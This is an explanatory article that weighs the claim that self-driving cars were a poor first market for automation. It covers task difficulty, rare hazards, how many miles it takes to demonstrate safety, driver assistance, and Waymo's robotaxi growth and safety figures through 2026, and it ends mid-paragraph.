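# Were self-driving cars a poor first market for automation? Task difficulty and the supply of human drivers

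## What is the argument against starting with self-driving cars?

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, brakes and accelerates using data from cameras and other sensors. Engineers have built experimental versions since the 1980s. Companies in the United States and China now sell rides in driverless cars, called robotaxis. The largest American operator is Waymo, which began as a Google project.

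Some engineers, economists and founders think cars were a poor first market for automation. A first market is the first large commercial use for which companies develop and sell a technology. These critics argue that driving is among the harder jobs to automate fully, and that people who can drive are easy to find. A truck that hauls rock along a private road at a remote mine has a simpler job, and it does work that the mine struggles to hire people for.

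### Levels of automation and the operating area

The word "self-driving" covers products that have little in common. The Conversation's *We were told we'd be riding in self-driving cars by now* describes the six levels into which SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts them. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed and a Level 2 car with both, but the human watches the road and stays responsible. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, and the human has to take over when it signals. At Level 4 nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within set places and conditions. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere a person could drive.

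Driver assistance means Level 2 and below. For example, a commuter's car holds its lane and its distance from the car ahead while the commuter keeps watching the highway. A driverless service is Level 4, such as a Waymo that takes a traveller to the airport in Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. The two can look alike from outside for minutes at a time, but they differ in who has to cope when something goes wrong. Pronto, founded by the engineer Anthony Levandowski, sold a Level 2 kit for trucks at $4,999, and according to FreightWaves' *Anthony Levandowski talks state of autonomous tech, his new startup Pronto*, the kit also monitored the driver's eyes, face and hands. The monitoring was necessary because the kit still relied on the driver.

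Level 3 is awkward for the same reason. People with nothing to do stop paying attention, so they make poor backups. Human Transit's *Are Fully Driverless Vehicles Coming Soon?* calls this a "ravine of distraction" and doubts that the industry can get past it. The piece also assumes that driverless taxis need Level 5, which turned out to be wrong. Level 4 is enough for a taxi company because the company chooses where its cars go.

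That choice is the operating area (engineers say "operational design domain"), meaning the roads, weather and speeds in which a company lets a driverless system work. Riders see it as a boundary on the app's map, and someone who lives two streets outside it cannot get a car. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Weather sets limits too. *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) attributes the industry's preference for testing in Arizona and San Francisco to the trouble its cars had with snow.

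Restricting driverless cars to a set operating area makes the driving task narrower. A taxi that keeps to the dry, wide streets of a mapped suburb has a job somewhat closer to a mine truck's than to that of a car that must go anywhere. The difficulty of driverless driving therefore depends on the range of places and conditions the cars have to handle.

### Forecasts and money, 2009 to 2026

Good demonstrations of self-driving cars came early. Levandowski, who later worked on Google's self-driving project, sent a converted Toyota Prius from San Francisco's waterfront to Treasure Island in 2008, according to *From farming to mining, self-driving trucks are how humans do basic tasks* (Guerrero, Parker and Melendez, 2025). Google started its project in 2009 and turned it into Waymo in 2016, according to *Dmitri Dolgov*, Fridman's interview with a Waymo engineer who was there throughout. Andrej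 Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Dwarkesh Patel that he took a faultless ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and thought the product was very close.

Many others also predicted that self-driving cars would arrive soon, and they gave dates. In 2015 Elon Musk predicted that Teslas would be capable of "complete autonomy" by 2017. General Motors promised in 2018 to put cars with no pedals or steering wheel on the road the following year, then dropped the plan. Waymo promised a driverless taxi service in Phoenix by the end of 2018. Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?* (2019) reports that ten months after that deadline, the service covered part of the city, was open only to approved users and still had human safety drivers at the wheel. Ford's chief executive conceded that the industry had overestimated how soon the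 cars would arrive.

Chris Urmson's change of mind probably influenced engineers the most. He had helped lead Google's project and had hoped his young son would never need a driver's licence. By 2019 he expected self-driving cars to appear gradually over 30 to 50 years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took this forecast seriously because Urmson had built the cars and wanted them to succeed.

Venture capital investment in autonomous vehicles had passed US$100 billion by 2021, according to The Conversation, and a critic in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cites the same round figure in criticizing the spending. *Hitting the Books* (Autor, Mindell and Reynolds, 2022) reports that Uber spent billions on its own driverless unit and sold it in late 2020 to Aurora, which turned the technology towards trucking. But Starsky Robotics, a driverless-truck company, had already shut down in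 March 2020, according to *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (Crowe, 2020).

The economist John Quiggin was hopeful about self-driving cars in *Bad drivers should have their cars driven by robots (now with link)* (Quiggin, 2018). In December 2021, in *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (John Q, 2021), he called his enthusiasm "massively premature" and tried to work out where it had come from. He had argued for years that computing was advancing rapidly while transport was not. When self-driving vehicles completed trials in the desert, he concluded that computing was finally transforming transport, though the trials had solved only the easiest part of the problem. He also wanted it to be true, since he had never liked driving and was nearing the age at which people give it up. Once he had taken a position, he defended it against commenters who had the better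 case.

His first mistake, the instructive one, was to take a success inside a very small operating area for a success at driving in general. But he retracted his view when opinion of self-driving cars was near its lowest. Oreskovic's "winter" followed ten months later, and *Self-driving cars are underhyped*, a Slow Boring article by another commentator who had felt let down by the early promises, argues that the disappointment then became excessive. In October 2026 Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), and its service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

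Investors' expectations recovered less completely. In September 2019 Morgan Stanley cut its valuation of Waymo by 40%, to $105 billion, which implies an earlier estimate of about $175 billion. Fortune (2026) gives the value in March 2026 as $126 billion. A bank's estimate and a later valuation are not strictly comparable, but Waymo was valued at less with thousands of cars carrying the public than Morgan Stanley had thought it was worth before the service worked.

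### The premises, and who holds them

The case against starting with cars has no single author. Different people hold different parts of it, and it has to be put together:

1. Driving with no human is harder than narrower tasks that machines could take over.
2. Human drivers are plentiful.
3. Automation pays best where tasks are simple and workers are scarce.
4. So cars were a poor first market.

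The oldest part of the argument is that driving is unusually hard to automate. In Fortune's *The hype over driverless cars* (2015), the researcher Steven Shladover said that a driverless car would be orders of magnitude harder to develop than a pilotless airliner, because cars travel close together, have little room to manoeuvre and meet jaywalkers, work crews and potholes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Four Management Lessons From Self-Driving Cars* adds that driving combines several problems that are each hard alone, that mistakes can have dire consequences, and that many tasks in modern jobs are free of these difficulties. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, told Patel in 2025 that a dishwashing robot can break a dish, correct itself and learn, whereas a car's mistakes are too serious to learn from in that way. But Levine also thinks that handling objects is in some ways a much harder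 problem than driving, so the premise that other work is easier to automate holds for hauling rock along a fixed route but would be false of many jobs that people find easy.

The claim that drivers are plentiful is usually a claim about price, and hardly anybody defends it for the labour market as a whole. Ashley Nunes, a researcher at MIT quoted in R Street Institute's *The true flaw of driverless cars isn't the tech*, concluded that robotaxis cannot compete with the gig economy, where drivers work ride by ride through an app. Outside taxis, the premise looks weak. The Conference Board's *Driver Demand Despite Self Driving Cars* says demand for truck, bus and taxi drivers far exceeds supply, and Streetsblog USA's *AVs can do more than just serve people* (2026) reports that bus systems have cut routes because they cannot staff them. Having a driving licence doesn't mean someone will take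 a split shift on a city bus. The premise is strongest for ride-hailing, where someone with a suitable car can start work quickly, but The Conference Board's inclusion of taxi drivers is evidence against it even there.

Most of the support for the idea that automation pays best where tasks are simple and workers are scarce comes from founders and consultants. Levandowski, whose company moved on to driverless quarry trucks, told Guerrero and colleagues that he automates trucks "because the task is clear". They drive to the loader, take the material, drop it and come back. His trucks also work in remote parts of Brazil and Alaska that are short of workers. He sells these trucks, so he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. *Don't Worry, Waymo, You Can Still Catch Up*, a 2026 essay by Pethe, a consultant on automation in older industries, explains the head start of mines and farms by four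 conditions that robotaxis face in their hardest form, with labour costs as only part of the explanation. Streetsblog USA applies similar reasoning to buses. Staffing is the main reason that agencies cut thinly used routes, so a driverless bus could save a service that would otherwise close for lack of drivers.

Cringely came close to the argument's conclusion in *Whatever happened to baby steps?*, written in 2018, a week after an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. He feared that the companies were "simply trying to do too much too soon". In 2019, Levandowski complained to FreightWaves that everyone had focused on driverless cars from the start because they were "sexy and magical". Pethe calls the robotaxi a latecomer but, as his title suggests, does not say that Waymo should have begun elsewhere.

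His history shows that cars were not the earliest market. Caterpillar's driverless mining trucks went into commercial use in 2013, well before robotaxis were open to the public. The complaint makes better sense as a claim that cars got most of the attention and a very large share of the money when easier and better-paying work was available.

Even in that form, the argument's three premises show at most that other markets would have paid sooner. To conclude that cars were a mistake, one must also assume that a new technology ought to go first to the market that pays soonest, and an investor could reasonably deny that. Plentiful drivers are also a sign of a large market. Autor and colleagues count more than three million commercial vehicle drivers in the United States, and a company that could do even part of their work cheaply would have far more to sell than one that served every quarry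 in the country.

The premise that human drivers are plentiful applies to robotaxis, not to cars that people drive themselves without pay. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, lists the possible advantages of automated driving: greater safety, travel for people who cannot drive, and time that passengers can use for something else. These apply to a privately owned automated car as well as to a taxi, and the supply of taxi drivers hardly matters to a family that wants its own car to do the school run.

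### Wrong place to begin, or bad business?

Critics often conflate the claim that cars were the wrong first market with the claim that robotaxis are a bad business at any time, but the two claims need separate evidence.

Arguing that cars were the wrong place to begin means comparing what happened with a history in which the same engineers and money went to mines, farms, buses or better driver assistance. Driver assistance belongs on that list because, as Autor and colleagues point out, a driverless car has to compete with a human driver whom computers are also making better. Whether robotaxis are a bad business is a separate question about costs and fares. Nunes is addressing that question when he says that a robotaxi replaces the cost of a driver with the cost of inefficiency. So was Karpathy in October 2025, when he told Patel that Waymo had few cars because they were not economical, and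 that people in remote centres were still doing some of the work. Karpathy admitted that he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system, and he expected the cost problem to be slow and difficult to solve but not permanent, so his remarks lend little support to the words "at any time".

Whether robotaxis become profitable is a separate question from whether self-driving cars were a good first market. Robotaxis might earn good money in the 2030s, and the first $100 billion might still have achieved more, sooner, if spent on other machines. Or robotaxis might never make a profit, but the effort to build them might have produced software and trained engineers that made every later driverless machine cheaper.

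It would count against the claim that cars were the wrong place to begin if tractors and mine trucks turned out to run on methods first developed for cars. Pethe sees a common set of techniques emerging across all these machines, though he expects taxi developers to learn from mining more than the other way around. It would also count against the claim if narrower markets proved too small to pay for the research, or if investors would never have put as much money into quarries.

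The claim that robotaxis are a bad business is easier to test. A fleet would refute it if its fares covered the cost of its cars, its remaining labour (remote assistance, cleaning, charging and recovery) and the miles it drives empty. It would have to do this for years without investors' support, at fares riders will pay when they could choose a human driver. The number of rides is weaker evidence, because a company can sell rides at a loss. That applies even to the 1.5 million driverless rides that Waymo gave in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). A profitable fleet still would not show that cars were the right place to begin. A company deciding whether to run robotaxis next year should ignore the money already spent on development, because it cannot be recovered. But that money, and the decade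 of work it funded, are most of what is in dispute about whether the industry should have started with cars.

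## Why is driving without a human harder than narrower automation?

Driving without a human is harder than narrower automation in large part because a person who watches a car steer itself is still its backup. A company that removes that person has to replace the backup as well as the steering.

### What the car loses with its driver

Suppose a car reaches the scene of a collision, where a police officer is waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. In a car with driver assistance, the person at the wheel sees the officer and takes over, so the software never has to understand a hand signal. A robotaxi has to recognise that the painted lines no longer apply, work out what the officer wants and cross the centre line without hitting oncoming traffic. It can ask for remote assistance, which is help from a person elsewhere, but the software has to handle the situation until the answer comes.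 If the car stops to wait, it may block an ambulance.

Shladover's Scientific American article *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*, written around 2021, describes this remote work. Staff at a fleet centre advise cars on how to get round an obstacle, tell them when an odd situation justifies breaking a traffic rule, and identify objects that the software cannot. This help works for problems that can wait several seconds, but not when a child runs out from between parked cars, because a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 44 feet every second.

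Drivers also compensate when equipment fails. Low sun can blind a camera, and smoke or rain can scatter the light that a sensor needs. If lane-keeping fails in the glare, a commuter can take over the steering. A driverless car has to detect that a sensor is supplying bad data, ignore it and keep driving with the others. Shladover concluded that driverless systems need much higher safety assurance than driver assistance, which can rely on a human to step in.

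A self-driving car on public roads can injure pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to the risk. A driverless truck in a fenced-off quarry has few strangers near it, and it can usually stop safely when its software has low confidence in what to do.

### Rare cases

Most driving is easy. The hard part is handling the many situations that are each rare but together determine whether a system is safe. Engineers call these situations the long tail.

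Rare hazards make driving hard to automate because there are so many kinds of them. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds, such as a mattress falling off a truck or a loose horse on an exit ramp, and that each occurs once in 100 million miles. A car will then encounter a rare hazard about every 10,000 miles, which is roughly a year of driving for many people. But a company that has tested its cars for a million miles will have encountered only about 100 of the 10,000 kinds, and the rest will be new to its software. A human driver who has never seen a horse on a ramp still knows that horses bolt, while software that learns from examples may have no relevant example to draw on.

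Driving more miles helps prepare self-driving cars for rare events, and so does simulation. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) that its fleet now drives millions of miles a week and encounters one-in-a-million events every week. It simulates others. Replaying recorded traffic proved inadequate because the recorded cars don't respond to the simulated robotaxi, so Waymo uses simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts when its car brakes or swerves.

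A simulation can include only the rare situations that its makers, or the models they train, can generate. Waymo concedes that driving with nobody at the wheel turns up situations that human supervisors or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". Restricting the operating area removes some rare cases, such as black ice on a mountain pass, but does little about others, such as mattresses in the road.

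### How reliable are human drivers?

In the 2022 essay *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance estimates the reliability that a driverless car has to match. Vance starts from roughly one death per 100 million miles on American roads and assumes that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, which means human drivers make a fatal mistake about once in ten billion decisions. For comparison, Vance cites text-generating models from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which failed about three times in 100,000, a rate roughly 300,000 times higher.

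The death rate is more certain than the number of decisions per mile. Since 2014 it has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), which gives between about seven and nine billion decisions per death. The figure of 100 decisions a mile is a guess. At 30 miles an hour it amounts to one decision every 1.2 seconds, which seems reasonable for a busy street but too many for an empty highway. With ten decisions a mile, the answer becomes about one death per billion decisions, and with 1,000 it becomes about one per 100 billion. Vance called the figures rough and argued that humans come out many orders of magnitude ahead however one does the calculation, which is right as far as these two inputs go.

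The average also holds whether or not decisions are independent, since it is only the number of deaths divided by the number of decisions. Independence matters when an engineer turns the average into a design target. Suppose a car crashes only if it makes three wrong decisions in a row, and each decision goes wrong once in 1,000 times. If the errors are independent, all three go wrong together once in a billion times, and fairly ordinary software is enough for a very safe car. But a car that mistakes a white truck for open sky will probably keep making the same mistake over the next few tenths of a second, so the risk is closer to one in 1,000. This is a good reason to fit several kinds of sensor, since radar can detect a truck that fog hides from a camera. Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

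Drivers make mistakes all the time, and the calculation is most misleading if it suggests otherwise. The American Automobile Association's *A report of driving errors made by 10,860 licensed drivers* (1965) counted 143,695 errors, or one every 0.4 miles. In *Ascertainment of On-Road Safety Errors Based on Video Review*, Dawson, Uc and colleagues had a driving instructor review video of 111 drivers aged 65 to 89 on a 35-mile route. The drivers averaged 35.8 errors each. Most were small, such as touching the centre line or rolling through a stop sign, but an average of 2.1 per drive were serious, such as entering an intersection on a red light.

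Younger drivers might do better, but close calls are common too. Researchers working for NHTSA, the American road safety agency, compared drivers who had few crashes and near-crashes with drivers who had many. The safer group still averaged 195 crashes and near-crashes per million miles, compared with 1,438 for the other group. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) defines a near-crash as a situation that requires braking or swerving close to the limits of the vehicle. At one death per 100 million miles, even the safer group's rate equals nearly 20,000 crashes and near-crashes for each death.

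So nearly all errors end harmlessly, because the driver corrects them, somebody else gets out of the way, or the lane is wide enough. Readers who commented on Vance's essay made this point, and one added that a person who sees something puzzling ahead slows down. A driverless car can do that too. Its software can make far more than one bad decision in ten billion, provided that the car recovers from almost all of them. Vance's figure is a requirement for the whole car, so comparing it with the error rate of a single model makes the gap look wider than it is.

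Another objection is that the average includes drunk drivers. Alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, according to figures collected in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). Leaving out those deaths but keeping all the miles would raise the standard from one in ten billion to about one in 17 billion, a small change on this scale. The higher standard may still be fairer for a taxi company, whose cars mostly replace sober drivers.

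Vance expected AI to eventually become as reliable as humans. Waymo appears to have reached that level for injuries within its operating areas. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as for human drivers.

### Why safety takes so long to prove

A company also has to show that its cars are safe, which takes an enormous amount of driving because deaths are so rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much in a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

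Their simplest case is a fleet that has not killed anyone. Call the chance of a death in any one mile F. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers, one needs n to be so large that a fleet exactly as dangerous as humans would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death. Solving for n gives

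n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for very small F, the logarithm of 1 − F is almost exactly −F. Human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so n comes to about 275 million miles.

That is the minimum distance. By similar reasoning, a single death along the way raises it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its own death rate accurately, or to show that it was safer than human drivers rather than equally safe. The table gives their answers for deaths, and for injuries and crashes, which are more frequent.

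| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

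The closer a fleet's death rate is to that of human drivers, the more miles it takes to detect the difference. Confirming that the rate is 5% lower would take 215 billion miles, while confirming that it is half as high would take roughly 1.1 billion by the same formula.

In 2016, test fleets were too small to cover these distances in a reasonable time. Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks. But nobody would want 10,000 unproven cars on the road, and a small fleet would take years to collect the evidence needed to justify a large one.

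By August 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver, CleanTechnica reported, almost the 275 million required in the simplest case. But that figure applies only if nobody has died and the same system drove every mile, and Waymo has kept changing its software and vehicles. The human benchmark also covers every road in America, including rural highways, and it includes motorcycles. Kalra and Paddock chose it for cars that could drive anywhere, and they noted that a fleet with a narrower use would need a different benchmark.

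Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure much earlier, and companies reasonably rely on them. But a driverless car might have few ordinary collisions and still, very rarely, do something catastrophic that no sober human would do. Crash counts would not reveal that for a long time.

Few other kinds of automation face this problem. If a business can tolerate one error per 1,000 invoices, software that sorts them can pass the equivalent test by sorting about 3,000 invoices without an error. The test might take an afternoon, and nobody gets hurt if the software fails.

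### From a good demonstration to a product

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that some kinds of work have a large gap between a demonstration and a product, and that the gap is widest where the consequences of failure are worst. To explain why demonstrations no longer impress him, he mentioned that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself along roads in 1986.

He described the work in between as a "march of nines". The first nine is a system that works 90% of the time, the second is 99%, and the third is 99.9%. Each nine takes about as much work as the one before. He estimated that the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

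A robotaxi that completes 99% of its trips without trouble can look like a success. A visitor who takes one ride will almost certainly have no trouble. Someone who commutes in it both ways will have a problem every 50 working days or so, and at 99.99% the same commuter could go about 20 years without one. But the company has to deal with problems across its whole fleet. At 99.99%, about 150 of Waymo's 1.5 million California rides in September 2026 would have gone wrong.

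Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had six of the 14 driving skills they looked for, and it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. At that rate, a ten-mile demonstration would end without a crash about 97% of the time, so a faultless ride gives a passenger or investor almost no evidence that a car is ready.

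Nobody knows whether each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, will keep taking the same amount of work. Patel objected to Karpathy that developers spent much of the past decade on basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already have. A car with such a model might respond correctly to a person waving it down the road without any special training. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this ability the models provide without further work. If Patel is right, cars were a hard first market partly because developers started in 2009, before the methods existed, and a company that starts now has an easier job.

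Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on that by developing end-to-end systems, in which one neural network takes in raw sensor data and puts out steering commands. In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale on which it operates. He said that even the best models make things up, and a car on the road cannot start over when that happens.

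Waymo has moved partly in the same direction. It began with many small models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to detect when a light turned green, and has merged them into fewer, larger ones. It also uses models that process images and language to interpret unusual scenes, such as an officer's hand signals, though these models are too slow to control the car from moment to moment. But Waymo rejects leaving everything to one network whose reasoning nobody can inspect. A separate system in each car checks every path the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

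Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends favour Waymo, which has the longest record and the most driverless miles. Waymo's blog post contains no test results for the end-to-end systems the company tried. Its claim about those systems is believable because it has the most experience, but a rival could disprove it by safely running a large driverless fleet on one.

### Keeping the driver

The critics' most obvious alternative is driver assistance. An automatic emergency brake stops the car if a collision is about to happen and the driver hasn't reacted. When it misses a hazard, the driver is usually no worse off than in a car without one, so a brake that prevented only half of the collisions ahead of it would still be well worth having. A robotaxi with the same success rate would be dangerous because it has no driver to avoid the rest. Driver assistance can therefore go on sale at a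 much lower level of reliability.

Insurance data give a rough idea of what driver assistance achieves. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites figures in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, but 86% and 90% fewer than people driving the latest cars with driver assistance. This implies that people driving the latest cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and about 20% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Small rounding differences could shift these estimates by several points, and newer cars differ from older ones in more than their software, so driver assistance may not explain the whole reduction.

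Per mile, removing the driver seems to do far more for safety than helping the driver, but driver assistance reaches many more miles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If cars with a 20% lower injury rate replaced average ones for 1% of those miles, they would prevent about 25 times as many injury claims in a year as Waymo's cars would have prevented over all of their 270 million miles, assuming a 90% reduction. This evidence gives the critics a good case that assistance was the quicker way to save lives, though carmakers were selling it anyway and it isn't clear that more money would have sped it up much.

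David Mindell, an MIT historian, engineer and pilot, argued in 2015 that keeping a human in the system was the better goal in itself, based on 40 years of using machines in extreme environments (Dizikes, 2015, *Should cars be fully driverless?*). Engineers had expected underwater vehicles to become fully automatic, but found them more useful with even a little communication with people. Apollo's planners at first expected astronauts to be little more than passengers, but astronauts landed on the moon with a computer's help. Airliners have autopilots, but their crews still make small corrections and catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers.

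Mindell aimed for what he called the "perfect five", the middle of a ten-point scale of automation devised by his MIT colleague Tom Sheridan. He told IEEE Spectrum that more automation is not always more advanced. Soviet spacecraft, for example, were more automated than American ones mainly because their computers were worse. He also observed that crash statistics record the mistakes people make but not the accidents they prevent.

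His forecast has held up less well. He expected fully driverless vehicles in places such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases, where little changes, but robotaxis now work on public streets in more than a dozen American cities. They still rely on remote assistance, so he was right that a person would remain somewhere in the system. His examples also come from work such as moon landings, in which the operator is a small part of the expense. A taxi company has a much stronger financial reason to remove the driver.

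Supervised automation has the same weakness as Level 3, because the person watching stops paying attention, and better software makes this worse. A driver who has to intervene every ten miles will stay alert, but a typical driver whose car needs help once in 10,000 miles will intervene about once a year, perhaps with a second or two to work out what is wrong. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which distraction played a part in 10% of fatal crashes, and those drivers were mostly doing all the steering themselves. There is little reason to think that drivers with less to do will concentrate better. Product names can add to the problem. Shladover complained in Scientific American that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had seriously confused the public about systems that needed constant supervision.

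This objection is serious for cars that steer themselves for hours while a person watches. Waymo, which has an interest in saying so, calls the idea of improving such a system until it needs no driver a "false summit". Driver assistance is easier when it keeps the driver busy, so the objection has much less force against emergency braking, where the person is still driving and the brake acts only when something has already gone wrong.

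### Text and code

Software that writes text and code is a poor example of narrower automation, because its work is broad. People use it to write legal letters, school lessons and whole computer programs. Karpathy told Patel that driving is just one of thousands of things people do, and that software engineering is broader. If difficulty depended only on breadth, driving would have been easier to automate.

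Unlike a self-driving car, software that writes text or code can usually wait for someone to check its work. A programmer can read the code, test it and discard it if necessary, so a bad first draft wastes only a few minutes. MIT Sloan Management Review expected AI to take over the easier parts of office jobs first. Copying software is also nearly free, while each additional robotaxi requires building another car. Karpathy noted in October 2025 that two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had not existed a year earlier, and he expected huge demand. Self-driving cars, by contrast, took decades to get from the first demonstrations to paying passengers.

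Text is harder to automate when no person checks the output. Vance worked on an AI system that took orders at McDonald's drive-throughs. A single offensive remark to a customer could end up in the news, so the language model could not write its own replies. People approved every line of dialogue in advance, and engineers built it in by hand.

Karpathy thinks code that runs a bank or a hospital raises the same difficulty as driving, because one mistake can open a security hole and expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel added that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. A coding system that was equally reliable for each piece of work would make mistakes much more often than every seven years, because it works without stopping.

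A company founded in 2009 to automate programming would probably have failed, because the language models behind today's coding tools did not exist. These points therefore don't mean that investors that year should have backed automated programming instead of self-driving cars.

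## What have driverless taxis in American cities achieved?

Waymo's cars gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026 with nobody at the wheel, so driving can be automated. Whether it is still hard enough to make cars a poor first market depends on where the cars can go, how safely they drive and how many companies have managed to run driverless services.

### Growth since 2020

Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 11 years after Google began the project, and it grew slowly for the next few years. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger report in *Rise of the machines* (2026) that Waymo's cars drove fewer than a million miles without a human driver in 2021 and 2022 together, nine million in 2023 and 40 million in 2024. The total had passed 220 million by the end of March 2026, according to the June 24 post in Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Three months later it was 271.3 million,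 according to Waymo's published safety data. In those three months the cars covered about as much distance as in the four years from 2021 to 2024. The 271.3 million figure covers only five areas and leaves out newer cities such as Miami, so the true total is somewhat higher.

Waymo's newest cities are Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where it began offering rides to people on a sign-up list in September 2026. On October 14 it opened the service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to that day's *From the road* (Waymo, 2026). The table shows the six areas with the most cars. It combines Waymo's mileage with fleet sizes and operating areas that Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, took from Bloomberg.

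| Area | Cars, September 2026 | Operating area (square miles) | Driverless miles to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 | 82 million |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 | 67 million |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 | 92 million |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 | 21 million |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 | 9 million |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 | not in Waymo's total |

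Most of the other cities had 100 cars or fewer. All the operating areas totaled about 1,600 square miles in September. Waymo added nearly 250 more in October, making the total slightly smaller than Delaware. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, or one mile in every 16,000 that Americans drive.

Hardly any of those miles were in snow. Waymo says the cities in its crash data get no appreciable snowfall, so a winter in Denver will be a new test, though with only a few dozen cars at first.

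*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, up from about 4,000 in October 2026, and to pay for some of them out of $5 billion it has borrowed. Stumpf also reports an earlier goal of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. To meet it, Waymo would have to double its October fleet in about ten weeks. The industry has a poor record of meeting deadlines, and these goals come from unnamed people familiar with the plans.

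### A record month in a weak quarter

California requires robotaxi companies to report their rides, which makes it the best place to check Waymo's growth. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard's analysis of the regulator's figures. But its third-quarter total of 4.08 million rides was 3% lower than the second quarter's. Weekly rides fell from about 315,000 in June to an average of 288,000 in July and August before jumping in September.

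Hubbard links the dip to a halt in freeway driving that lasted more than two months and ended in late July. Without freeways, a ride across Los Angeles takes much longer, so some people will call a human driver instead. September's rides were only 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April, so most of the year's growth had come before the spring. Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles than in the second quarter, but they had no passenger for nearly half of all miles.

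Waymo has permission to grow much further in the state. In August the regulator approved service across 18 counties, and the area on which Waymo reports grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. The number of rides in each tract is redacted in the public version of the filing, so the larger area shows where Waymo may operate but gives little indication of where people are riding.

Waymo aims to give one million rides a week nationally by the end of 2026. California had about 55% of its cars in September. If cars in other states were equally busy, Waymo was giving about 650,000 rides a week across the country. The real number may be lower, since people in a new city take time to start using the service. Even from 650,000, Waymo would need to grow by about half in three months, and California took a year to grow that much. The target looks hard to reach on time, but missing it would mostly reflect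 limited demand or too few cars, and would not show that a computer can't do the driving.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Waymo's own comparison covers the most driving, 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. The company estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

Waymo's researchers build this human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo used, which excludes freeways. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so they weight each part of a county by its share of Waymo's driving. They also raise the number of injury crashes, because federal researchers estimate that people don't report 32% of them to the police. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments,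 and any resulting error probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

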